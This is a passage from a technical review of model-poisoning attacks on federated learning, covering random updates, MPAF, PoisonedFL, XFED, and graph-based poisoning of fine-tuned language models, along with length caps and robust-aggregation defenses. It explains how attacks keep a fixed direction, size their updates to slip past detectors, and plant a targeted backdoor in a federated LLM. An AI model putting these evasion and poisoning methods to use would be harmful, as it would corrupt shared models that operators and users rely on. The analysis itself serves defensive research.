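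All three attacks rely on enormous updates, so an obvious defense is to limit length. The server sets a cap M and replaces each update u by

u / max(1, ‖u‖/M)

where ‖u‖ is the update's length. With a cap of 3, an update of length 30 shrinks to a tenth of its size and one of length 2 stays as it is. The direction never changes.

In *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019) had tested this defense against backdoors. They first considered discarding updates longer than the cap, but an attacker who knows the cap can stay just below it, so shrinking works equally well. Discarding is stricter against an attacker who doesn't know the cap, because a shrunken malicious update still enters the average at the full permitted length.

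The model learned to recognise handwritten digits, with 30 devices per round. One of these was malicious and scaled up its update to make the model misread certain people's 7s as 1s. In most rounds, 90% of honest updates had a length below 2. Capping update length at 3 stopped the backdoor with almost no loss of accuracy on the main task. A cap of 5 was too loose to stop the backdoor alone, but adding a little Gaussian noise, which is also what a random attacker sends, helped without reducing accuracy much.

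Cao and Gong tested the cap only against MPAF, using Fashion-MNIST and the trimmed mean. In their work on multi-round consistency, Xie and colleagues tested it against both MPAF and random updates, with 1,200 honest and 240 fake devices, a tenth of which took part in each round. They set the cap in every round to the average length of the honest updates, which a real server could only estimate. The server then averaged the capped updates. The table gives error rates in per cent.

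| Dataset | Random, no cap | No attack, capped | Random, capped | MPAF, capped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 90.0 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 31.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 90.0 | 15.6 | 16.5 | 43.7 |
| Purchase | 99.2 | 8.3 | 9.0 | 26.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 90.0 | 35.0 | 34.7 | 90.0 |
| FEMNIST (handwritten characters) | 95.2 | 26.2 | 26.8 | 87.3 |

Without a cap on update size, random noise reduced every model's accuracy to chance. With the cap, random noise raised the error rate by less than one percentage point on every dataset, while MPAF still raised it by 18 to 61 points.

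The random attack's only strength is the size of its updates, and a cap on their length removes it. On average, 24 of the 144 devices in a round were fake. If each fake update were as long as the cap allows, independent noise would move the model by about 3% of that length, and a coordinated push would move it by 17%. The cap limits the push in each round, but attackers can repeat it, and these models trained for thousands of rounds.

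### Choosing the cap

In Cao and Gong's test, the model reached 85% accuracy without an attack or a cap. Under MPAF, the highest accuracy with any cap was 68%, at a cap of around 100. Tighter caps narrowed the gap between the attacked and unattacked models, but mainly by lowering the unattacked model's accuracy.

The short training run probably contributed to this. With 200 rounds and a global learning rate of 0.01, a cap of 1 would limit the model's total movement to about 2. Sun and colleagues' cap of 3 did little harm because most honest updates were already shorter than that.

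*Fake or Compromised?* found the same trade-off on CIFAR-10. Without an attack, accuracy was 78.9% with a cap of 0.5 and 83.7% with a cap of 2. When an attacker hijacked 10% of the devices and used a stronger crafted attack, accuracy fell by 37 points under the tighter cap and 74 under the looser one.

A fixed cap also protects less as training proceeds. Honest updates shrank as the model converged, and with the cap at 0.5, they were clearly shorter than the cap after about 1,500 of the 2,000 rounds. The fake updates kept a length of exactly 0.5, so each fake device then had more influence than an honest one.

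A server can avoid this by lowering the cap as honest updates shrink. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes how Google already adjusts caps during training, though for differential privacy, which requires a limit on each user's influence. The server can set that limit from a quantile of the update lengths. Fake devices have only modest influence over such a cap. If the server used the median length and 100 of 1,100 devices sent enormous updates, the cap would rise from the 50th to the 55th percentile of the honest lengths.

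Caps are more useful against an attack that would otherwise undo the training in a single round. *Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization* (2026) tests a "shift-back" attack, in which malicious devices wait until they form a majority of those selected and then push the model back to its starting point. In a test on MNIST with 20 devices, five of them malicious, no robust rule withstood this attack without a cap. With a cap, the attack can push the model back only a limited distance in each such round, and honest devices can regain that distance when they are back in the majority. MPAF doesn't wait for a majority, and it gives honest devices no similar break in which to recover.

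### Whether fake devices can get in

Cao and Gong wrote partly in reply to Shejwalkar and colleagues, who estimated that a model poisoning attacker could realistically hijack no more than 0.01% of devices. At that share, most rounds would include no malicious device if the server selected only a few participants. Fake devices at a 10% share avoid this problem, and MPAF worked about equally well whether the server selected 1% of the devices per round or all of them.

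The reply depends on the server admitting the fake devices. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that it won't, and argue that a company facing millions of fake accounts should improve its checks before deploying federated learning. Google's system, described in *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (2019), uses Android's remote attestation to help ensure that only genuine devices and apps take part. An emulator would have to defeat that check before it could send anything. *XFED* (Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan, 2026) also regards the need to pass verification as a weakness of fake-device attacks, and assumes malware on real devices instead.

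*Fake or Compromised?* considers fake devices implausible in Gboard or Siri but realistic in apps built on insecure third-party software, or in models trained on users of social networks with many fake accounts. It assumes that each fake device costs $1, so adding 10% more devices would cost $100 million in a system of a billion phones, but only $100 in Cao and Gong's system of 1,000 devices.

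## Why random updates cancel out over many rounds, 2025

Cao and Gong suspected that simple attacks fail under robust rules because the attacks' direction keeps changing. At the computer vision conference CVPR in 2025, Xie and colleagues presented measurements of these changes and an attack, PoisonedFL, that avoids them. It picks a random direction at the start and pushes the shared model that way for the whole training run. Like the random attack, it uses no information about honest devices, yet it ruined models under defenses that made random noise almost harmless.

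### How often attacks reverse themselves

In each round, a malicious update pushes some parameters up and others down. Xie and colleagues define the flipping rate as the share of parameters that a malicious device pushes in the opposite direction from the previous round. They measured it on MNIST under the trimmed mean, with one fake device for every five honest ones.

The 2020 crafted attack had access to every participating honest device's model. For nearly the first 1,000 rounds, its flipping rate was about 10% and the shared model had a high error rate. The flipping rate then climbed, staying above 40% for roughly the last 1,500 rounds, and the model recovered. The model's final error rate was 5.7%, compared with 2.1% without an attack.

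The flipping rate of MPAF never fell below 35%, which is surprising for an attack that always pulls towards the same poor model. This is probably because the pull on a parameter reverses whenever the parameter passes its target value.

The researchers give no flipping rate for random noise, but it must be about 50%, since each new draw is as likely to be positive as negative. In a simple model where every push has the same size and each parameter's push changes sign between rounds independently with probability f, the total push after T rounds is about √(T(1 − f)/f) times as long as the push in one round.

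| Flipping rate | Example | Total after 6,000 rounds, in single-round pushes |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | New zero-mean noise every round | 77 |
| 40% | 2020 crafted attack, late in training | 95 |
| 35% | MPAF at its steadiest | 106 |
| 10% | 2020 crafted attack, early in training | 232 |
| 0% | Fixed direction | 6,000 |

By this estimate, MPAF's updates accumulate little more than random noise would, and even a flipping rate of 10% cancels most of their effect. The estimate is too low if some parameters flip constantly while others never do, because the updates to those that never flip add up in full.

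The measurements don't prove that flipping caused the 2020 attack to weaken. That attack opposes the honest updates, which point in a consistent direction only while the model still has much to learn. A model early in training may also be easier to disrupt for other reasons, so the early stage of training could explain both the low flipping rate and the high error rate.

### Results against eight defenses

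PoisonedFL's attacker tries to move the model so far in a random direction that it becomes useless. This attacker knows as little as MPAF's but adjusts the size of the updates based on how the shared model has moved.

Xie and colleagues tested the attack on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, Purchase, CIFAR-10 and FEMNIST, with the same 1,200 honest and 240 fake devices as in their tests of capped updates. They used plain averaging and eight defenses, three of which are new here. FLAME groups updates by direction and discards suspicious groups. FLCert trains ten models on separate groups of devices and uses the majority prediction. FLDetector monitors the devices for 300 rounds, removes those whose updates are inconsistent over time, and restarts training with the median.

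The table shows percentage error rates on MNIST. The fifth column gives the error rate under the most damaging of five crafted attacks with access to every honest update.

| Rule | No attack | Random | MPAF | Best attack given honest updates | PoisonedFL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 2.1 | 90.0 | 90.0 | 97.9 | 90.0 |
| Multi-Krum | 2.1 | 2.6 | 2.8 | 6.8 | 75.3 |
| Median | 4.7 | 3.7 | 8.7 | 8.5 | 86.5 |
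| Trimmed mean | 2.1 | 3.0 | 11.3 | 6.8 | 88.7 |
| Cap on length | 2.3 | 2.7 | 31.0 | 6.9 | 90.3 |
| FLTrust | 3.4 | 3.4 | 3.4 | 12.6 | 88.7 |
| FLAME | 2.9 | 2.8 | 2.7 | 4.3 | 88.6 |
| FLCert | 3.3 | 3.4 | 6.5 | 4.6 | 88.1 |
| FLDetector | 4.7 | 4.7 | 4.7 | 99.7 | 90.0 |

The random attack did as little damage under the other defenses as under the cap, changing the error rate by about one percentage point or less. PoisonedFL brought most of the defended models close to the 90% error rate of random guessing.

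Results on the other datasets were similar. The next table averages the error rates over all five datasets and eight defenses, excluding plain averaging. Min-Max and Min-Sum are crafted attacks that keep each malicious update about as close to the honest updates as the honest updates are to one another.

| Attack | Receives honest updates | Average error rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 19.3 |
| Random | No | 19.9 |
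| Little is Enough | Yes | 20.1 |
| Crafted attack of 2020 | Yes | 27.5 |
| Optimised version of the 2020 attack | Yes | 28.5 |
| MPAF | No | 29.4 |
| Min-Sum | Yes | 34.6 |
| Min-Max | Yes | 35.6 |
| PoisonedFL | No | 82.6 |

Little is Enough did hardly more damage than random noise, even though it had access to every honest update. MPAF did more damage than three of the five attacks with that access, despite having none itself. Much of the lead held by Min-Max and Min-Sum comes from their results against FLDetector. Without those results, their averages would be about 29% and 28%.

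PoisonedFL was not always the strongest attack. On Purchase under the trimmed mean, it produced an error rate of 54%, compared with 70% for the 2020 attack. It was weakest on Purchase under FLAME, where it raised the error rate only from 12% to 28%. On CIFAR-10, 5% fake devices were enough for PoisonedFL to defeat every defense except Multi-Krum and FLAME.

Given these results, an attack that uses honest updates and does more damage than fresh noise may not owe its advantage to that information. Some or all of the advantage could come from pushing the model in a more consistent direction across rounds, since PoisonedFL beat the same baseline by a much larger margin with no information about honest devices.

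### Whether persistence explains the gain

Several additional tests support Xie and colleagues' explanation. They repeated the attack on CIFAR-10 with six random directions. The error rate was between 88% and 90% under a cap and under FLTrust, and between 81% and 87% under FLAME. The direction made little difference, so the attack didn't depend on a lucky choice or on knowing where the model was vulnerable.

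The attack could also work without the defenses failing completely in any single round. On Purchase, about 32% of the malicious updates got past Multi-Krum and 44% got past FLAME. If a third of the updates get through and all push the model in the same direction, their effect still builds up at a third of its full speed. However, FLAME limited the damage far better than Multi-Krum despite letting more updates through, so the share that gets through can't fully explain the damage.

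Persistence also helps an attack evade FLDetector, which treats inconsistency over time as a sign of malice and so easily detects fresh random noise. PoisonedFL's fake devices send more consistent updates than honest devices do, and FLDetector classified all the fake devices as honest on every dataset.

The Little is Enough attack is a difficult case for this explanation. In the version Xie and colleagues tested, malicious devices shift every parameter upwards from the honest average by less than one standard deviation. Because the shift is upwards in every round, it shouldn't cancel out, yet the attack had almost no effect even under plain averaging. Honest devices may have corrected the shift as fast as it accumulated, or shifting all parameters upwards may do relatively little harm.

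The same attack was much more effective in an earlier study, which already attributed its success to accumulation over time. In 2020, Karimireddy and colleagues trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with 25 workers, five of them malicious. Little is Enough clearly lowered accuracy under every robust rule they tried, unless honest workers sent running averages of their gradients. The workers used small batches of 32 images, and the researchers point out that this makes honest gradients vary more, so the attack is harder to detect.

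Their proof that a server can't fully defend itself if it ignores past rounds also puts a lower bound on the harm. On some problems, the model's expected error stays above the minimum by at least the order of

δσ²/μ

where δ is the malicious share, σ² is the variance of the honest gradients and μ measures how sharply the error curves around its minimum. More rounds don't remove this excess. Remembering past rounds helps only if malicious devices keep their identities. If a different set of devices can be malicious in each round, the bound applies to every method, which is a concern where an attacker can easily replace one fake account with another.

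### A fixed random direction as a control

Besides persisting across rounds, PoisonedFL has all its devices send the same update and adapts the update's size to the server's behaviour. The random attack uses a huge fixed scale, and if each device draws its own numbers, the updates partly cancel within each round as well as across rounds.

Suppose the server caps every update at a length of 1 and averages 144 updates per round, 24 of them from fake devices. The table applies the earlier calculation of how pushes add up to show how far the fake devices would push the model in 6,000 rounds if honest training corrected nothing. It separates the effect of the fake devices sharing a direction from the effect of keeping that direction from round to round.

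| | New direction every round | Same direction every round |
|---|---|---|
| Each fake device has its own direction | 2.6 | 65 |
| All fake devices share one direction | 13 | 1,000 |

When each device keeps its own direction across rounds, the total push is about 25 times as large as with ordinary random noise, compared with only about five times when devices share a direction that changes every round. Honest devices would correct some of the push, but persistence would probably still matter more than coordination in a run this long. PoisonedFL (bottom right of the table) differs from ordinary random noise (top left) in both respects, so comparing the two can't show how much each change contributes.

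A random direction that the attacker draws once and keeps would therefore be a better control than fresh noise for any attack said to exploit honest updates or knowledge of the aggregation rule, and it requires no more information. If the new attack does better than this control at the same update length and degree of coordination, repeating an arbitrary direction can't explain the difference. Fresh noise is still worth including as a model of a faulty device, which wouldn't be expected to repeat its errors.

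None of these studies ran this control in full. Xie and colleagues came closest, testing two simplified versions of their own attack on CIFAR-10. In the first, the fixed random direction had the same magnitude for every parameter, while the overall size of the updates still adapted. It did about as much damage as the full attack under most defenses, but much less under some, including Multi-Krum and FLTrust. The second used a constant, very large update size. It worked about as well as the full attack under the median, the trimmed mean and a cap, but much less well under Multi-Krum and FLDetector, which reject whole updates or devices.

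These results suggest that a fixed random direction would be a strong baseline under rules that only trim or shrink updates, and that an attacker needs more skill to get past rules that reject them. But the researchers did not test a version of PoisonedFL that combined the two simplifications, or one that used a new direction every round but was otherwise unchanged. The second test would have directly measured the value of keeping the same direction.

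The direction also has to be random. Li, Xu and colleagues (2018), in *RSA*, tested both a fixed direction and Gaussian noise, though not to study persistence. They trained a classifier on MNIST with 20 workers, four or eight of them malicious. The malicious workers sent the value 100 for every parameter in every round in one attack, and fresh Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 10,000 in the other. Plain averaging withstood the constant vector but failed under the noise.

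That result is weak evidence against persistence because the constant vector happens to be harmless for this kind of model. The classifier, a softmax regression, computes each digit's score as a weighted sum of the pixels and predicts the digit with the highest score. Adding the same number to every weight raises all ten scores equally, so the prediction stays the same. The noise was also 100 times larger. A fair test would use a randomly drawn direction and match the lengths of the updates.

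Updates that keep pushing in a fixed direction form a pattern across rounds that fresh noise lacks. Xie and colleagues designed a detector that counts how often each device's updates change sign from one round to the next, and it accurately identified devices using the unmodified PoisonedFL attack. A slightly less regular version of the attack escaped detection and still reduced the models to guessing. They also limited how far the model could move from its starting point. This lowered the error rate, but it remained high because limiting the distance doesn't correct the direction.

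### Attackers who do not coordinate

PoisonedFL's fake devices can easily share a direction if they all run on one attacker's computer, but hijacked phones are harder to coordinate. Mouri and colleagues estimate that an attacker who needed 20% of a million devices would have to keep 200,000 phones in contact with a control server, which firewalls might detect and whose failure could end the attack. They therefore propose "non-collusive" attacks, in which malicious devices generate their updates without sharing information.

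The random attack requires no collusion, since each device can draw its own numbers. Mouri and colleagues describe their work as the first to investigate non-collusive model poisoning, but this is true at most of attacks that try to evade robust aggregation rules. In 2025, *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* had explicitly assumed that malicious devices act independently when they add Gaussian noise or reverse their updates. *PoCQ* calls both attacks "blind" because each device uses only its own update. Reversal, unlike noise, has a systematic direction.

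The new attack, XFED, also has a systematic direction. Each hijacked device trains normally, then sends an update that works against its own result. It uses the shared model's history to estimate how far it can deviate without standing out. The devices don't communicate, but they all run the same malicious program on the same shared model, so their updates can still shift the model in the same direction.

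The paper's formulas define a device's update as its complete set of trained parameters, which suggests a specific reason for this alignment. Taken literally, working against that update means pulling the parameters towards zero, and the devices would pull in nearly the same direction because they all start from the same model. Random weights have a similar effect on average. This reading would also fit the finding that XFED did about as much damage on MNIST when the devices held very different data.

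Mouri and colleagues compared XFED with six attacks, including PoisonedFL, on six datasets with 20% of the devices malicious. The table shows how many percentage points two of the attacks reduced accuracy by. SignGuard is a defense that groups updates by their proportions of positive and negative values. The MNIST test ran for 275 rounds, with all 100 devices taking part in each. The Purchase test ran for 500 rounds, and 1% of its 10,000 devices took part in each.

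| Rule | XFED, MNIST | PoisonedFL, MNIST | XFED, Purchase | PoisonedFL, Purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 81.4 | 83.6 | 70.7 | 72.1 |
| Median | 12.2 | 8.3 | 44.7 | 43.2 |
| Trimmed mean | 15.2 | 14.0 | 61.0 | 62.2 |
| Multi-Krum | 12.5 | 4.7 | 40.2 | 41.4 |
| SignGuard | 81.2 | 6.9 | 72.8 | 4.6 |
| FLAME | 79.2 | 3.6 | 71.0 | 4.4 |
| FLTrust | 7.4 | 7.2 | 2.9 | 3.6 |

XFED did far more damage than PoisonedFL under SignGuard and FLAME. Under the first four rules, the two attacks did nearly equal damage on Purchase, although PoisonedFL's fake devices had no training data.

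PoisonedFL did much less damage on MNIST here than in its designers' tests, lowering accuracy under the median by 8 points instead of 82. Mouri and colleagues suggest that the attack is sensitive to its settings and poorly suited to small groups of devices. Shorter training may also have contributed, since the attack's steady push had only 275 rounds to accumulate instead of 6,000. The data distribution is a less likely cause, because Xie and colleagues found PoisonedFL equally effective when all devices held similar data.

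The two studies also differ on FLTrust. PoisonedFL defeated it on all five datasets in the first study, but in the second it was the most reliable defense against every attack. Mouri and colleagues therefore recommend it, provided the server's own data are balanced. When 90% of those data came from a single class, accuracy on Purchase without an attack fell from 74% to 60%, and the damage from XFED roughly doubled.

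The XFED comparison shows that attackers can do serious damage without communicating. Because its six attacks included neither random noise nor simple reversal, it does not show how much of XFED's advantage over other uncoordinated attacks comes from its careful choice of update size. Reversal would be the more informative baseline for that question because, like XFED, it gives independent devices a common direction.

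## Random updates against fine-tuned language models, 2023 to 2026

The experiments described so far mainly measure how much an attack reduces a model's accuracy. Kai Li and Hanlin Cai of the University of Cambridge, with various co-authors, also measure how closely malicious updates resemble honest ones, because a server may discard updates that look unusual. In their tests on language models, random updates did little damage and stood out clearly from honest ones. The small damage fits earlier findings, but Li and Cai's definition of the random attack doesn't explain why its updates stood out.

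### The comparison attack in the device papers

This line of work began with *Data-Agnostic Model Poisoning against Federated Learning* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2023), which considered an attacker that has no training data but overhears the models that honest devices send over a wireless network. The attacker uses these models to generate one that resembles them but raises the shared model's error. In the main test, five honest devices trained a support vector machine, a simple classifier, on images for 100 rounds.

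The researchers compared this with what they call the existing model poisoning attack. They describe a fake device that imitates honest devices' training samples and sends fake models, rather than one that sends random numbers. One of the studies they cite for this attack trained a neural network to replicate honest devices' data, which is a form of data poisoning.

On MNIST, the existing attack lowered the accuracy of the devices' own models from 91% to 80%. Under the new attack, accuracy fell from 75% to 55% on one device and from 92% to 59% on another. The results for the shared model are less conclusive because the researchers give no figure for the existing attack. Under the new attack, the shared model's accuracy fluctuated around 82%.

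The existing attack produced models much farther from the shared model than honest models were, and the new attack produced models that were closer than the honest ones. Li and colleagues conclude that a server could detect the existing attack more easily than the new one. But the existing attack doesn't send random numbers, so its distance from the shared model isn't evidence about random updates.

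They also give a formula for the lasting harm. Suppose the attacker claims Dₐ of the D data samples in the system, its model may lie at most d from the shared one, and L limits how fast the error can change with the parameters. The excess error then levels off at

2DₐLd / (D − Dₐ)

This result has a plausible form, since harm grows with the attacker's share of the data and with the distance the server allows. However, the proof doesn't establish the result because it uses Jensen's inequality in the wrong direction, treating the mean of a square as no larger than the square of the mean.

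In *Leverage Variational Graph Representation For Model Poisoning on Federated Learning*, Li, Yuan and colleagues (2024) extended the attack by letting the attacker select which overheard models to learn from. Other device papers by Kai Li and co-authors used Gaussian noise as the comparison.

### Seven agents training a language model

Cai, Dong and colleagues (2025) argue in *Graph Representation-based Model Poisoning on Federated LLMs in CyberEdge Networks* that current defenses for federated language models rely mainly on distance-based outlier detection or limits on the size of updates. An attack that resembles honest updates on those measures might get past them. Cai, Dong and colleagues (2025) propose such an attack, GRMP, in *Graph Representation-based Model Poisoning on the Heterogeneous Internet of Agents*, and the second version of the paper compares it with a random baseline.

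Seven participants with non-IID data fine-tuned a shared language model over 50 rounds to sort articles from the AG News dataset into four topics: world, sports, business, and science and technology. Two of the participants (29%) were malicious, a larger share than in most of the earlier experiments.

The agents trained only small adapters, using low-rank adaptation (LoRA). LoRA freezes the original weights and, for each selected layer, trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product BA is added to that layer's weights. For a layer with 768 inputs and 768 outputs, a rank-8 adapter has 12,288 trainable numbers, compared with 589,824 in the full weight matrix.

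The experiments compare three attacks:

- **Random model poisoning (RMP):** the fitted variant, which draws updates from a Gaussian matched to honest ones.
- **ALIE:** the papers' abbreviation for the Little is Enough attack, which slightly shifts the honest average.
- **The proposed attack:** the malicious agents learn how parameters in honest updates relate to one another, then generate updates that preserve these relationships while raising the shared model's error.

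### Accuracy under averaging

Cai and colleagues obtained these results with DistilBERT, a language model with about 67 million parameters:

| Attack | Accuracy (%) | Loss (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 92.0 | – |
| ALIE | 89.45 | 2.6 |
| RMP | 89.39 | 2.6 |
| GRMP | 81.69 | 10.3 |

GRMP did about four times as much damage as either baseline. The baselines differed by 0.06 percentage points, or about five of the 7,600 test articles, so the slightly lower figure for random updates is not meaningful.

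Even the 2.6-point loss may have little to do with the content of the malicious updates. Later experiments in this series list between five and seven honest agents, which suggests that all seven were honest in the unattacked runs. If so, an attack also removes two agents' training. By the earlier calculation for the fitted variant, the average under RMP would be about as accurate as an average of four honest updates, mainly because those two agents' honest updates are missing.

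With non-IID data, those two agents may also have held a large share of the articles on one topic. ALIE and RMP may have produced nearly identical results because most of the loss came from the missing agents, which both attacks have in common. A run with five honest agents and no attackers would show whether this is the case.

Variation between runs could also account for a difference of this size. Cai's *HMP-GNN*, a later code repository, reports results for DistilBERT with LoRA on a subset of AG News, with two of ten agents trained on wrong labels. Accuracy under averaging had a standard deviation of 6.6 points over three runs. Those runs were short, so they probably varied more than runs of 50 rounds would, but a single loss of 2.6 points is still weak evidence that random updates did any harm.

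### Larger models and larger adapters

Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) tested AugMP, a successor to GRMP, in *Graph Representation Learning Augmented Model Manipulation on Federated Fine-Tuning of LLMs*. They again used five honest and two malicious agents over 50 rounds, but with three models and a second dataset, Yahoo! Answers, which has ten topics. They split the data randomly and unevenly using a Dirichlet distribution, with a low concentration of 0.3 that made the agents' data quite different.

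The table shows roughly how many percentage points AugMP reduced the shared model's accuracy by. The third column gives the share of parameters that the agents trained with adapters of rank 8.

| Model | Parameters (millions) | Share trained | Loss on AG News | Loss on Yahoo! Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 67 | 1.31% | 10 | 8.1 |
| Pythia | 160 | 0.83% | 26 | 13 |
| Qwen2.5 | 500 | 0.22% | 5.8 | 11 |

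Cai and colleagues don't state the corresponding losses for the baselines. They report that ALIE and RMP lowered DistilBERT's accuracy but had much less effect on larger models such as Qwen2.5.

Size alone may not explain why random updates did less harm to the larger models. The three models also differ in architecture and pretraining text, and agents trained a smaller share of the parameters in the larger ones. If the adapters make up only 0.22% of a model, the attacker cannot change most of what the model learned in pretraining.

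The researchers varied adapter size only under AugMP. The next table shows percentage accuracy on Yahoo! Answers. In the largest setting, they trained all the parameters of DistilBERT and Pythia, and rank-256 adapters for Qwen2.5.

| Model | No attack, rank 8 | AugMP, rank 8 | AugMP, rank 32 | AugMP, rank 128 | AugMP, largest setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 70.9 | 63.3 | 63.5 | 61.2 | 52.6 |
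| Pythia | 64.0 | 49.1 | 44.8 | 53.3 | 52.4 |
| Qwen2.5 | 68.3 | 53.9 | 56.2 | 59.4 | 60.2 |

Training more parameters made DistilBERT less accurate under attack and Qwen2.5 more accurate, while Pythia followed no clear pattern, so adapter size alone doesn't explain vulnerability. Accuracy without an attack is given only for rank 8 adapters, so it's unclear whether larger adapters helped Qwen2.5 resist the attack or would have improved its accuracy by the same amount without one.

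These figures also don't quite match the losses reported for the same dataset. At rank 8, Pythia lost 15.0 points and Qwen2.5 lost 14.4, compared with 13 and 11 in the previous table. If the discrepancy comes from variation between runs, that variation is about as large as the damage RMP did to DistilBERT on AG News.

AugMP also made the honest agents' own models less accurate, because every agent starts each round from the poisoned shared model. Their average accuracy fell by 9 to 22 points on AG News and by 3.5 to 7.2 points on Yahoo! Answers. This comparison was only between AugMP and no attack, so it doesn't show how much random updates harm honest agents' models.

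They also give two examples in which a poisoned Qwen2.5 mislabelled business articles and gave a fluent justification. It labelled one article, about petrol prices and weak sales at Walmart, as "World" on the grounds that Walmart operates globally. The examples don't show that the attack caused the errors, because they don't include the unattacked model's answers to the same articles. An unattacked model also makes mistakes, and business news is easy to confuse with world news.

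### Distance and similarity

Cai and colleagues measured resemblance in two ways. The first is the Euclidean distance ‖u − g‖ between an agent's update, u, and the aggregated update, g. The second is the cosine similarity between two agents' updates, u and v:

(u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Doubling an update can move it far from the average without changing its cosine similarity to any other update, because cosine similarity depends only on direction, while distance also depends on length.

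| Attack | Distance, compared with honest updates | Cosine similarity, compared with honest updates |
|---|---|---|
| RMP | Much larger | Lower in early rounds, higher later |
| ALIE | Much smaller | Higher throughout |
| AugMP | About the same | About the same |

The result for ALIE follows from its definition. If both malicious agents submit the honest average shifted by one standard deviation in every parameter, their updates lie about 0.71V from the aggregated update, where V is the typical distance of an honest update from the honest average. Honest updates lie about 1.04V from the aggregated update. A smaller shift brings the malicious updates even closer to it.

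The same calculation fails for RMP. Updates drawn from an accurately fitted Gaussian should be about as far from the honest average as honest updates are. In a system of seven agents, they should be slightly closer to the aggregated update than honest updates are, because each random update makes up a seventh of the aggregate and pulls it towards itself. With equal weights and independent draws, the typical distances are 0.87V for the random updates and 1.02V for the honest ones. Fitting the Gaussian to only three of the five honest agents gives almost the same result, and unequal weights don't reverse it.

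### Why the random updates might lie so far away

One explanation is that the researchers scaled up the random updates. Cai and colleagues cite MPAF for RMP, but MPAF's random baseline multiplies zero-mean noise by a million instead of fitting the noise to honest updates. The AugMP paper cites both MPAF and Fang and colleagues, who used fitted noise. Cai's repository labels its Gaussian attack "USENIX Security '20", which also points to Fang and colleagues.

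The accuracy figures rule out scaling as extreme as MPAF's. Under plain averaging, noise multiplied by a million would have reduced accuracy on four equally common topics to about 25%, but DistilBERT kept 89.39%. A small scaling factor is possible, but neither paper states one. The code for both papers is public and should show how the experiments generated the noise.

Alternatively, the attacker may have estimated a single mean and spread for all parameters together. Each random update would then be about as long as an honest one but contain no information about which parameters honest agents raise or lower. Suppose five honest updates have length 1 and a cosine of 0.5 with one another, and the overall mean is close to zero. The table shows the typical distances from the aggregated update under three versions of the attack.

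| How the attacker draws random updates | Distance, random | Distance, honest | Cosine between random and honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate mean and spread for each parameter | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.6 |
| The same, then doubled | 1.23 | 0.72 | 0.6 |
| One mean and spread for all parameters | 1.03 | 0.70 | 0 |

Doubling the updates or using a single fit for all parameters would explain the large distances, but the two would affect direction differently. Fitting each parameter separately should make random updates more similar to honest ones than honest ones are to each other, whatever the scaling factor. This matches the later rounds but not the early ones, where the low similarity is consistent with a single fit.

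The single fit might also explain the later rounds. Near the end of training, honest updates may almost cancel because each agent moves the model towards its own data. Five equally long updates that cancel exactly have an average cosine of −0.25 with one another. A random vector has a cosine near 0 with each of them, so it would be more similar to the honest updates than they are to each other. But unscaled random updates would then again lie closer to the average than honest ones, so matching all the reported patterns would require both a single fit and some scaling.

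Another possible explanation is LoRA. The researchers define an update using the product BA, but an attacker could fit Gaussians to B and A separately. In an extreme example with single numbers instead of matrices, one honest agent has B = 1 and A = 1, and another has B = −1 and A = −1, so both products equal 1. The Gaussian fitted to each factor has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Products of independent draws therefore average 0 and typically lie about 1.4 from the honest value, which makes the random updates outliers even though every number in them is plausible.

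Honest agents start each round from the same matrices, so they won't differ this sharply. Still, the example shows how a fit that works well for an ordinary update can fail for an adapter. It also shows why preserving the relationships between parameters, as GRMP and AugMP are designed to do, could matter more here than in earlier experiments.

### Which updates count as suspicious

Cai and colleagues conclude that both baselines stand out and are therefore easier to detect. That conclusion depends on what the server treats as suspicious, which differs among the papers in this series.

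In 2023, malicious models were considered well hidden if they were closer to the shared model than honest models were, but in 2026, ALIE's small distances were treated as a weakness. However, the distance test in the 2026 paper discards only updates that are too far away, so ALIE would pass it.

The first version of the GRMP paper has a detector that looks for unusually low cosine similarity, while the server in the 2026 paper discards updates with unusually high similarity, as a sign of coordination. The table shows which attacks each test should catch, based on the reported measurements and assuming that the server sets its threshold at the edge of the range for honest updates.

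| Test | RMP | ALIE |
|---|---|---|
| Distance too large | Caught | Passes |
| Similarity too low | Caught in early rounds | Passes |
| Similarity too high | Caught in later rounds | Caught |

Rules like Krum favor updates that are unusually close to the others. With seven agents and two attackers, Krum scores each update by its distances to the three nearest others. If both attackers send the same ALIE update, half a standard deviation from the honest average, its score would be roughly half that of a typical honest update, so Krum would probably select it. Krum would reject random updates as far away as those in the experiments.

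AugMP also had an advantage in the stealth comparison. Its attacker knows both of the server's thresholds and, unlike the baselines ALIE and RMP, adjusts its updates to satisfy them. The experiments then judge stealth by the same two measures. A test with a detector that the attacker didn't prepare for would better show whether the updates are hard to distinguish.

The attack's objective also includes the shared model's error on "an independent testing dataset". Taken literally, this means the attacker needs labelled examples as well as other agents' updates. The fitted random attack needs the updates but no examples, so comparing the two attacks doesn't isolate the value of learning how parameters are related.

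Another experiment by Cai and colleagues comes closer to doing so. They replaced the part of AugMP that learns these relationships with a simpler method based on the average honest update. The resulting updates were about 60% closer to the aggregate than honest ones and had about 80% higher cosine similarity, much like ALIE's.

The researchers report that this change reduced the damage on AG News by "about 12% and 20%" for DistilBERT and Pythia. If these are percentage points, the DistilBERT figure exceeds the 10 points of damage reported for the full attack. If they are shares of the original damage, the simpler version still did about 9 points of damage to DistilBERT and 21 to Pythia. On that reading, learning the relationships mainly made the updates look more like those from honest devices and added little to the damage.

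### Accuracy with a defense switched on

The reported accuracies for ALIE and RMP all come from servers that averaged every update. The 2026 paper defines distance and similarity thresholds but doesn't report accuracy after a server uses them to discard updates. The second version of the GRMP paper has no such test either.

The first version came closer. Cai and colleagues ran six agents, two of them malicious, for 20 rounds and repeated the experiment ten times. The server used a detector whose similarity threshold adapted to the updates it received, and the malicious agents' updates passed it throughout. But the attack was targeted. It aimed to make the model label business articles containing financial words as sports news, and it succeeded for about 62% of them.

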